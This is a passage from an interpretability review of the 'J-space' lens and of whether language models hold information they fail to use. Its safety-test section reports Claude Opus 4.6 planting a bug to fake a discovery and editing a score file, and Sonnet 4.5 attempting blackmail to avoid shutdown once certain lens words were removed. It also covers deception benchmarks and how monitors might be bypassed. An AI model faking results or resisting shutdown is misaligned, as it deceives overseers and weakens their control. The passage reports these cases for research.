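| The part of the direction inside the J-space | 61% |
| The part outside | 28% |
| The part outside, with the concept's J-space content held fixed | 6% |

The part of the direction inside the J-space accounted for only about 10–15% of the direction's variance but most of its effect. A probe could therefore read a concept mainly from a part of the hidden state that matters little to the task. This fits Tiwari and colleagues' finding that most features aligned with a truth probe had little influence on the model's answer.

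The comparison somewhat favours the lens, because the method selects directions for their effect on the output. But it selects the "spider" vector for its effect on the word "spider", not on "8", so the selection does not guarantee the two-hop result.

The same swap can also change the model's answers to several kinds of question. After the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps (40%) worked at normal strength and 101 (53%) worked at double strength. Swaps between countries worked 42 times out of 48, but swaps between numbers never worked at normal strength. Failures were most common when the lens had shown the original concept only weakly.

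Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the edit would have changed at most one answer. But all the copies would change if later layers made them from the edited state. The swaps therefore show that many computations depend on the shared representation, but not that each one reads it directly.

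### What works without the J-space

A model can use the same information through the J-space in one task and without the J-space in another. Gurnee and colleagues gave passages in Spanish and other languages to Sonnet 4.5, then swapped the name of the language in the J-space.

| Task | Usual reply | Reply after swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
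| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | Yes |

The pattern was similar across eight passages. "Spanish" appeared in the lens during all four tasks, so finding a concept in the J-space does not show that the model is using it. But the researchers edited only the question's tokens, so the model could have taken the language directly from the unedited passage when continuing it.

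In another experiment, the model had to continue text whose lines had a fixed width. It broke the lines in about the right places, so it must have tracked their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared and it answered "46". Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed the answer to "65" but did not move the line breaks.

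The researchers then suppressed the J-space as a whole. At every position, across a range of layers, they removed the 10 most active lens vectors, except those for words the model was already likely to say next. Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently and did about as well as before at classifying sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and extracting answers from a passage. Its performance on two-hop reasoning fell almost to zero under the strongest suppression. It did much worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 on translation, summarisation, analogies and trivia questions. Its performance on arithmetic problems fell much less when it could write out its reasoning, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

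Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between flexible and automatic processing. But most of the tasks the model could still do required it to choose a label or copy a phrase, while most of those it did worse on required it to produce its own content. It also did worse on simple trivia questions, although they may need only one fact. The suppression did not affect likely next words, but it did affect words the model would need later in its reply, so some of the decline may have occurred because those words became harder to produce.

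### A prediction about unused information

If this account is right, a model should be able to use information outside the J-space in practised tasks but fail when a task calls for an unfamiliar combination. A probe should still be able to read the information in both cases.

The paper gives good evidence that information can be readable and useful without entering the J-space. The researchers built a probe for past tense and removed the part of it in the J-space. Past-tense sentences raised the probe's reading by about six standard deviations, but "past" still ranked far down the lens's list. In a related experiment, the model continued a passage in the right tense even though "past" never appeared in the lens.

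The claim about unfamiliar combinations is harder to test, because the model usually brings information into the J-space when a question requires it. For example, the researchers asked when the events in the passage took place, and "past" appeared there. They do not know what causes a representation to enter the J-space. Their experiments show that removing content from it causes errors, but they do not show that a model's ordinary errors occur because the content never entered it.

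The closest evidence comes from earlier work by Bogdan and Lindsey, which Gurnee and colleagues cite. They found that a model represented facts about a person or thing in one form while the text discussed it and in another form afterwards. The model could answer explicit questions only from the first form.

A more direct test would start with two-hop questions that a model gets wrong even though it answers correctly when asked about each fact separately. Researchers could check whether a probe detects the bridge entity in states where the lens does not. Adding the entity to the J-space should then correct more answers than adding an unrelated concept at the same strength.

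One result suggests that a model can combine some pieces outside the J-space. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, swapping the lens vector for 4 or 17 had almost no effect on Sonnet 4.5's answer, but swapping the vector for the intermediate result, 21, affected it. Small additions may be so familiar that they need no shared representation, or the lens may miss the form in which the model represents small numbers. The paper has no independent measure of familiarity. It suggests defining a task as automatic if the model can do it without the J-space, but then the prediction that automatic tasks don't need the J-space would be true by definition.

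### Concerns that do not stop the output

Information can also enter the J-space without determining what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no accepted right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then began its reply with the option it had not preferred. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens immediately afterwards, yet the model argued for that option in 88% of cases and ended its reply in another 11%. When they instead began the reply with a factual error, or with a choice that clearly did not suit the person described, the model argued for it only 3% of the time.

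The model's tendency to continue what it had already written may have outweighed an objection, much as it outweighed the harm signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku's late refusal. To test whether the objection had any influence, the researchers would have to remove "BUT" and see whether the reply changed.

They found similar signs in safety tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model failed to find a bug in some code, so it planted one and prepared to present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" as it decided to add the bug, before any such word appeared in its text. In another test, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and the lens showed "manipulation". These may be failures of preference rather than integration. "Fake" could just as easily be part of the plan as a concern about it, and we can't tell which from a list of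 words.

In other cases, an unspoken concept did affect the decision. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 could have used an executive's secret to avoid being shut down, but it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional". After the researchers removed these and related words from the J-space, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. It still declined in the other runs, often because it judged blackmail to be wrong.

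The lens could help monitor such behaviour with little computation, since it needs only one matrix multiplication per layer. But Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space. They consider the lens useful alongside other auditing tools but incomplete on its own.

### Training what a model would say if interrupted

If a model reasons with representations of things it could say, changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there, even when nobody asks it about the situation. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with counterfactual reflection training on Haiku 4.5.

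The researchers had the model work on 10,000 tasks and stopped it at a random turn in each. They then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To get the target answer, they gave the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and the model applied the relevant ones to the task. Finally, they removed the principles from the prompt and trained the model to give the same answer. The training rewarded only this answer, not the work before it.

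The researchers tested the model on two benchmarks without asking it to reflect. In the first, the model saw 27 transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to write a short progress report. In the second, it played 100 professional roles with hidden instructions to deceive the user. Scores range from 0 (open disclosure) to 1 (full deception). They also removed the lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection that had become more active after training.

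| Benchmark | Original model | After training | Original, words removed | After training, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bugs | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the invented bugs, training lowered the score by 0.18, but with the words removed the trained model was only 0.03 better than the original. The improvement therefore depended almost entirely on those words' vectors. On the hidden instructions, removing the words made both models more deceptive, but the trained model's advantage fell only from 0.33 to 0.25. Much of the change on this benchmark must therefore come from other words or from outside the J-space.

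The first benchmark is also fairly similar to the training. A request for a progress report interrupts the agent's work, as the reflection questions did, and the model only has to admit to a deception that has already happened. The second benchmark is a better test of whether the effect carries over to new situations. In both benchmarks, removing words such as "honestly" could make an admission harder to write as well as harder to consider, so it would help to compare the effect with that of removing the same number of words that appear about equally often in honest and dishonest replies.

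### How closely the J-space resembles a workspace

Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the modern version of global workspace theory, responded to the study in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They call the finding a landmark but point out several differences from the brain. The J-space is a set of directions in ordinary units, whereas the theory predicts neurons specialised for broadcasting. The brain also sustains the contents of its workspace through feedback loops, which a transformer lacks within a single pass.

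They also objected that the first draft had not shown "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. If entry is gradual instead, a signal may go unused simply because it is weak. Anthropic then tested inputs that mixed the vectors for two countries in varying proportions. In early layers, the hidden state changed smoothly with the mixture. From about 38% of the network's depth onward, it usually settled on one country or the other.

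The J-space can hold about 25 active words at once, which also seemed too many, since human working memory is typically estimated to hold three or four items. But many of those words belong to the same idea. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, the lens detected about six of them across all the workspace layers and only one or two in a single layer. Dehaene and Naccache accept that this suggests a limited capacity but say it is unclear whether the limits resemble those of people.

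Following another of their suggestions, the researchers gave the model 63 prompts that implied a concept without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre. They then removed the concept, in this case "France", from the earlier workspace layers. The model could still name the country, but when asked to name a different one, it was about five times as likely to say "France" by mistake. This suggests that the model needed the representation in those layers to avoid the word, but not to produce it.

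Anthropic ran these experiments while Dehaene and Naccache were writing their commentary, so the commentary is not a separate test of the findings. But Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the results on an open model. His replication is in the collection *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, where their commentary also appears.

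#### What the lens can miss

The lens has vectors only for single tokens. "Blackmail" takes more than one token, so it appears as "black", and "photosynthesis" appears as "phot". A model's workspace could also contain a concept that the lens has no vector for. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built vectors for about 12,700 whole words by averaging the hidden states just before each word was likely to appear. With these, they could replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven and change the model's answer about the composer's nationality from Russian to German, which they couldn't do with the first fragments of the names. But this version of the lens sometimes shows the final answer too early and misses the steps before it.

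Even with complete words, the lens gives only an unordered list. If it shows both a weapon's name and "make", the list alone cannot show whether the model has joined them into a request for instructions or holds them separately. That distinction mattered in Claude 3.5 Haiku's late refusal.

The averaging is also an approximation. It treats the effects of small changes as linear and the same in every context, although a network's response depends on what else is present. The noise in early layers may mean that nothing there is ready to be put into words, or only that the average matrix fits those layers badly.

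### False premises in Minerva-7B

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) applied the lens to Minerva-7B, an open model trained on Italian and English. It paired each of 25 facts with a falsehood and presented the falsehood in five ways. When the question took the falsehood for granted, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?", the model accepted it for 18 of the 25 facts. When the prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model got only one to four facts wrong, depending on the wording. The model often held the correct answer but did not use it unless asked for it.

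The model made 29 errors across all the prompts. In 25 of these, the correct word was among the lens's top 10 at some workspace layer. Davide and Collovà then removed the direction for the false word at every position in those layers. This corrected 11 of the 25 answers and made three worse. Removing a random direction, or the direction for an unrelated word or the correct word, corrected none.

They interpret this as releasing an answer that the model had suppressed. But the false word, "London", was also in the prompt, so with its direction removed, the model may have processed the question as if it were simply about the capital of France. "Paris" could have appeared in the lens because the model associates it with "capital of France", even if the model had not detected the contradiction.

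The correction does not depend on the Jacobian lens either. Davide and Collovà repeated the removal using the output layer's vector for the false word, without the average matrix. This restored the correct word in 12 cases, compared with 13 for the lens, according to an automatic check.

They also trained a linear probe to distinguish true premises from false ones. It was 77% accurate at layer 10 of 32, but removing its direction from the workspace layers corrected none of the 25 answers. They conclude that a readable signal need not control what the model says. That is true in general, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. The probe was only about 61% accurate in the layers where they removed its direction. It also detected whether a premise was false, not which answer was correct, so if the model used that signal, removing it should have made the model less likely to notice the false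 premise rather than corrected its answer.

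## Whether missing and unintegrated information can be told apart in principle

To say that a network holds information without using it, we must be able to distinguish what it holds from what it lacks. Two arguments suggest that we can't. The first is that a network always holds everything about its input, so nothing can be missing. The second is that a network that fails to combine two pieces of information lacks a third piece, the combination, so every integration failure is a case of missing information. If either argument is right, whether we call information "missing" or "unintegrated" is only a choice of words.

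### The argument that nothing is ever missing

Information theory measures how much one thing reveals about another by how far it reduces uncertainty:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains after seeing $X$. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The data processing inequality states that no function $t$ can increase this mutual information:

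$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

Each layer of a network is a function of the one before, so no hidden state can contain more information about a request than the request's words do.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* adds that the hidden states contain no less information than the sentence. If different sentences always produce different hidden states, a reader with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence from the states, so the two carry the same information about grammar or anything else. A perfect probe would therefore reveal only something about language, not about the network.

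The assumption seems sound. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that different prompts lead to different hidden states, even though individual components of a transformer can discard information. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which tries to reconstruct text from GPT-2's last layer, notes that only one reconstruction is correct and that the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

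But this argument also applies to networks that don't know the chemistry. The words "bleach" and "ammonia" determine whether the mixture is toxic, so any state that determines the words has full mutual information with the danger. This is true whether the state belongs to a chatbot that knows the chemistry, one that doesn't, or even a network with random weights. Mutual information therefore can't be what people mean when they ask whether a chatbot knows that the mixture is dangerous, because it gives all three the same score.

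The same problem affects a formula that *Attention Deficits in Language Models* proposes for "information is present but not used". It defines a model's routing efficiency as

$$\eta = \frac{I(C;A)}{I(C;h)}$$

where $C$ is the correct value, $A$ is the model's answer and $h$ is the final hidden state. A low $\eta$ is supposed to mean that the model ignores what it holds. But if the hidden state determines the prompt, and the prompt determines $C$, the denominator is always the full uncertainty about $C$. An untrained network that answers at random would have an efficiency of zero and look like an extreme case of unused knowledge. In practice, the paper estimates the denominator from a probe's performance, which measures something more useful: how much a limited reader can extract.

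### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build this limit into the definition. They start from a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction rules that the reader is able to apply. The remaining uncertainty is the average surprise under the best of those rules:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big]$$

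where $f[x](y)$ is the probability that rule $f$ gives to $y$ after seeing $x$. The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with seeing nothing:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, the usable information equals the mutual information. With a smaller set it can be much lower. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with an opponent's plans as the plain text but is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. Decrypting the message increases its usable information, whereas the data processing inequality implies that no processing can increase its mutual information with the plans.

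The staircase network is a numerical example. Suppose both switches are in random positions and the reader has to predict whether the light is on, which is initially uncertain by one bit. The state $(x_1, x_2)$ determines the light, so the mutual information is one bit. But a reader limited to linear probes can do no better than assign a probability of ½ in all four cases. This leaves one bit of uncertainty, so the usable information is $1 - 1 = 0$. A linear probe can guess right in three of the four cases, but its log loss in the fourth at least cancels the gain. If the network computes $\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ and stores it as a third number, a linear probe can give the correct answer a probability as close to 1 as we like, and the usable information rises to one bit.

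A related measure separates what a layer adds from what the input already offered. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) defines it in a form equivalent to

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}\big(\{B, h\} \to Y\big) - I_{\mathcal{V}}(B \to Y)$$

where $B$ is a baseline, such as the vectors for the individual words before the network processes them in context. With the two switches as the baseline, the layer that holds the third number adds one bit, while a layer that only passes on the switch positions adds nothing. The measure helps less with bleach and ammonia, because a linear probe can detect that pair from the two words alone, whether or not the network has joined them.

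Even when $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear readers, its definition also needs to limit the size of their weights, as Xu and colleagues do in one of their worked cases. If the state is $(x_1,\, x_2/1{,}000{,}000)$, a linear probe can still read the bottom switch perfectly by giving the second number a very large weight, but a later layer with ordinary weights would barely respond to it.

### Choosing the reader

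Distinguishing missing from unused information in a network's own errors still requires choosing a reader between two extremes. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, no information counts as missing. If it contains only the later layers exactly as they ran, no information counts as unused, because anything those layers did not use is by definition not usable by them.

A linear probe is one choice. Sobotka and colleagues relied on it when they replied that an accurate estimate is available to the model if later components could easily read it, whether or not the model acts on it. But a probe learns from labelled examples that the network may never have had. A better choice is to use the network's existing layers and test what they could do with a state if they received it, as patching between layers does.

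When a network identifies Lennon too late to look up his wife, it holds his name in a form that an earlier layer could have used, but that layer has already run. If no layer could get from Lennon to Ono, the fact that she is his wife would be missing. The two cases predict different results when a researcher moves the state that holds Lennon's name to an earlier layer. The network should then be able to reach Ono in the first case but not in the second.

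Baker and colleagues make a similar point about brains. A process in one area can't use a state in another if that state can't influence the process, or can't do so fast enough. They compare information in an unusable format to an encrypted file, which represents its contents only for those who have the key.

A language model can also acquire a reader late. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) follows Pythia, a family of open models with saved checkpoints, through pretraining. The hidden states of Pythia 6.9B encoded whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural before the model's own output layer expressed it. A choice between "is" and "are" depends on

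$$(u_{\text{is}} - u_{\text{are}}) \cdot h$$

where each $u$ is the output layer's vector for that word. Anything in $h$ at right angles to this difference cannot affect the choice.

The researchers then took hidden states from step 256 of Pythia 1B's training and read them with the output layer from step 1,000. Next-token loss fell by 1.50 nats, so the correct token became about 4.5 times as probable on a geometric average. For states from step 512, loss fell by only 0.15 nats. Only the output layer changed in each comparison, so the early model held information that its own output layer could not yet use.

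Even if only the network's own layers count as readers, the researcher must still choose which layers to consider. Trying every pair of layers gives a larger set of readers than fixing one pair in advance, and a larger set can reduce the remaining uncertainty but never increase it. Researchers who claim that a model holds a fact should therefore report which layers could use it, at which position, and how much they had to search to find those layers.

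### Whether a failure to combine is just a missing combination

The other argument starts from a true premise, that whenever a network fails to combine two pieces of information, the combination is missing. For example, a network that holds both switch positions but not their exclusive-or does not represent whether the light is on.

But the combination is also missing when the network lacks one of the pieces. Suppose one staircase network discards the bottom switch at the input, and another keeps both switches but never compares them. Neither represents the light. The first network's hidden state contains only $x_1$, which carries no information about the light when the switches are random, so no later layer could recover it, however powerful. The second network needs only one extra unit to compute it. It is correct to say that both networks lack the combination, but that description omits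 the difference that determines how to repair them.

The argument does show that the diagnosis depends on which pieces of information we count as needed, as it did with the weapon's name in Claude 3.5 Haiku's late refusal. A diagnosis should therefore include a list of them.

A network may also represent a combination without building it from its parts. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) studied models that learned compound concepts, such as "dax" for something both oval and horizontal. All the models failed its test of how predictions of the compound depend on the parts. One explanation it offers is that the models represent "oval", "horizontal" and "dax" as three separate symbols, and use only the "dax" symbol to make predictions. The parts would then be present but unused even when the model is right. The paper also acknowledges that its method of removing a concept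 may have failed.

An unused piece of information is therefore evidence of an integration failure only if the model answers incorrectly and would have answered correctly if it had used it.

### Whether an unused signal represents anything

Philosophers have proposed stricter standards than decodability for saying that a network represents something. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) turns three of them into experiments.

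- Information: a probe can predict the property from the hidden states on new inputs.
- Use: making the property harder to read, while leaving other properties alone, makes the output worse in the expected way.
- Misrepresentation: the state can be wrong about the property, so that correcting it improves the output.

If a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%, erasing the information about whether the subject is singular should move both towards 50%. A shift from "is" to "was" would be unexpected and would suggest that the edit had damaged something else.

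Harding's test for use works best on inputs that the model handles correctly, because a wrong answer can't get much worse. Integration failures are all wrong answers, so a researcher would have to show that the model uses the signal on ordinary requests, and then ask why it doesn't use it on requests where it fails.

The misrepresentation test can help here. If a model complies with a harmful request because it represents the request as harmless, correcting that representation should make it refuse. If it already represents the request as harmful, there is nothing to correct, and the fault must lie in a later step. However, the test requires an edit that changes the reading of every probe that could plausibly stand in for the later layers, and Harding considers it an open question which probes qualify.

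In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman holds that a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. The behaviour need not be successful. A map of Toronto is still a map when someone holds it upside down against the compass and reliably gets lost. A network can likewise represent something correctly but use that representation in a way that leads to consistent errors.

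Baker and colleagues call this kind of error "misuse". For example, a person who puts on prism glasses reaches to one side of an object, even though their visual system still contains the information needed to locate it. The fault is in the connection between seeing and reaching.

Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set four requirements for a belief, each a matter of degree.

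- Accuracy: the signal is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: it respects logic, so a statement and its negation get opposite values.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works across subjects.
- Use: the model tends to rely on it when it produces text.

A probe can meet one requirement and fail another. In earlier work by the same researchers, the accuracy of some truth probes fell from over 80% to 40–60% when the test included negated sentences.

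The accounts disagree about a signal that never has any effect, but mostly agree about one that fails only on some requests.

| Standard | Signal that never affects the output | Signal that usually does, but not on this request |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying information is enough | Represents the property | Represents the property |
| Harding | Fails the test for use | Passes on other requests and fails on this one |
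| Yetman | Fails the causal condition, which may not be necessary | Can meet all four conditions |
| Herrmann and Levinstein | Much less belief-like, however accurate | Can still be belief-like, because use is a tendency |

Most of the safety cases belong in the last column. A harm signal that normally leads to refusal is a representation by all of these standards, and a jailbreak that stops it from causing refusal does not change what the signal means. The philosophical objection is much stronger against a direction that a researcher has found with a probe but never seen affect anything.

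### Combinations that a list of features can't show

A reported integration failure may also be a failure of the tool. A sparse autoencoder represents a network's activations as a sum of separate features, so it will miss combinations of information if the network stores them in a form that such a sum can't capture.

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, proposes that networks encode two things in the same hidden state: which concepts are present, and how they combine. To test this, Claflin added two components to a sparse autoencoder with 50,000 features. One adds further linear combinations of the features. The other adds a term for each pair,

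$$\sum_{i<j} f_i f_j\,(v_i \odot v_j)$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $v_i$ is a learned vector, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number. A pair contributes only when both of its features are active.

The staircase network shows why this could matter. For switches that are 0 or 1, the third number, $\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, equals the product $x_1 x_2$. The best linear estimate of it from the two switches is $\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2) - \tfrac{1}{4}$, which explains two thirds of its variation. The error is $+\tfrac{1}{4}$ whenever the light is off and $-\tfrac{1}{4}$ whenever it is on. A tool that listed only the two switches would seem to describe the network's state fairly well, but it would leave out this error, which contains everything the network had added about the light.

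Claflin's results give the idea limited support. On layer 16 of OpenLLaMA 3B, training everything together reduced the reconstruction error by 41.3% compared with an ordinary sparse autoencoder, and reduced the distortion of the model's output probabilities by about half. But the linear component alone reduced the distortion by 50.9%, and adding the pairs raised this only to 51.9%, so most of the gain does not come from interactions between features. Claflin suggests that much larger autoencoders might learn some of these combinations as ordinary features. The new components make up about a third of the system's parameters, so part of the improvement may come from size.

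The features for combinations were also hard to interpret. The texts that activated them most strongly contained items such as the word "that" or closing brackets. Claflin had more success with a feature chosen for responding to the mixture of formality and emotion in a sentence. Changing its strength affected formal and casual emotional words differently, in a way that formality and emotion did not explain separately ($p = 0.027$). This result comes from one feature in one layer of a small model.

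The proposal is still a good reason not to infer a failure from a missing label. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, there is more evidence than a missing label, because switching on the combined feature changed the reply. Changing one piece of the request is a useful check here too, since a model that has joined the pieces in an unfamiliar form will still react to the change.

### Withholding an answer

A model may also hold a correct answer and be able to give it, but be disposed not to. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined a possible example in November 2025, in work they describe as preliminary. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-option questions. When they stated before the question that the user intended to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

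The model still seemed to represent which answer was right. Features that mark an option as correct were more active on the correct option in 93% of cases, although they were weaker than before. Normally, certain attention heads use these features to find the answer and copy it forward. After the harmful statement, the heads often attended to the wrong option instead. This rules out the idea that the heads retrieved the right answer and a later layer reversed it.

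The researchers traced the change to a feature that is usually active when the model declines a harmful request and offers an alternative. This feature combined with features for harmful content to reduce the heads' attention. Suppressing this one feature raised accuracy to 93%, and suppressing only its effect on some of the middle-layer heads worked equally well.

This is an integration failure by the definition used for the other cases, because the model represents the correct answer but does not use it in the decision. Yet the cause appears to be part of the model's refusal behaviour. Identifying where the information stopped can't by itself show whether the model failed to use the answer or withheld it.

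The pattern of a model's errors can help distinguish missing information from unintegrated information. If a model always identified the right answer and gave the other, it would score 0%, but each answer would carry one bit of information about which option was correct, because anyone could recover the truth by reversing it. If errors fall equally on both options, a score of 48.1% carries about 0.001 bits per answer, about the same as coin tosses. By contrast, the model that Jayabahu trained to lie to rivals was wrong every time, which requires it to use the truth.

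The internal evidence also counts against the idea that the model deliberately chose the wrong answer. The refusal feature responded to content that looked harmful and had almost no interaction with the features that mark an option as correct. When the researchers made the wrong option look more harmful to the model, accuracy rose to 81%, apparently because the heads now shifted attention away from that option instead of the correct one. However, making the correct option look less harmful did not reliably help, so this explanation is incomplete.

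Further experiments could separate the explanations more cleanly.

| Change to the experiment | If the model can't connect the answer to its choice | If it withholds to prevent harm |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress refusal features without adding information | Still fails | Answers correctly |
| State a harmful aim that the answer could not serve | Still fails | Answers correctly |
| Add an option to decline | Keeps guessing | Declines |

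Claude 3.5 Haiku's result in the first row favours withholding, but a refusal signal that merely disrupted the attention heads would produce the same result. The other two rows would help rule that out, because disruption should occur after any harmful statement, whereas withholding for a reason should depend on whether the answer would help.

The version of the model with only pretraining answered all 129 questions correctly even after the harmful statements. Later training must therefore have created this behaviour or extended an existing mechanism to these questions. This doesn't show that the behaviour is a policy, because training a model to refuse harmful requests in conversation could spread by accident to a format in which it must pick A or B and cannot refuse.
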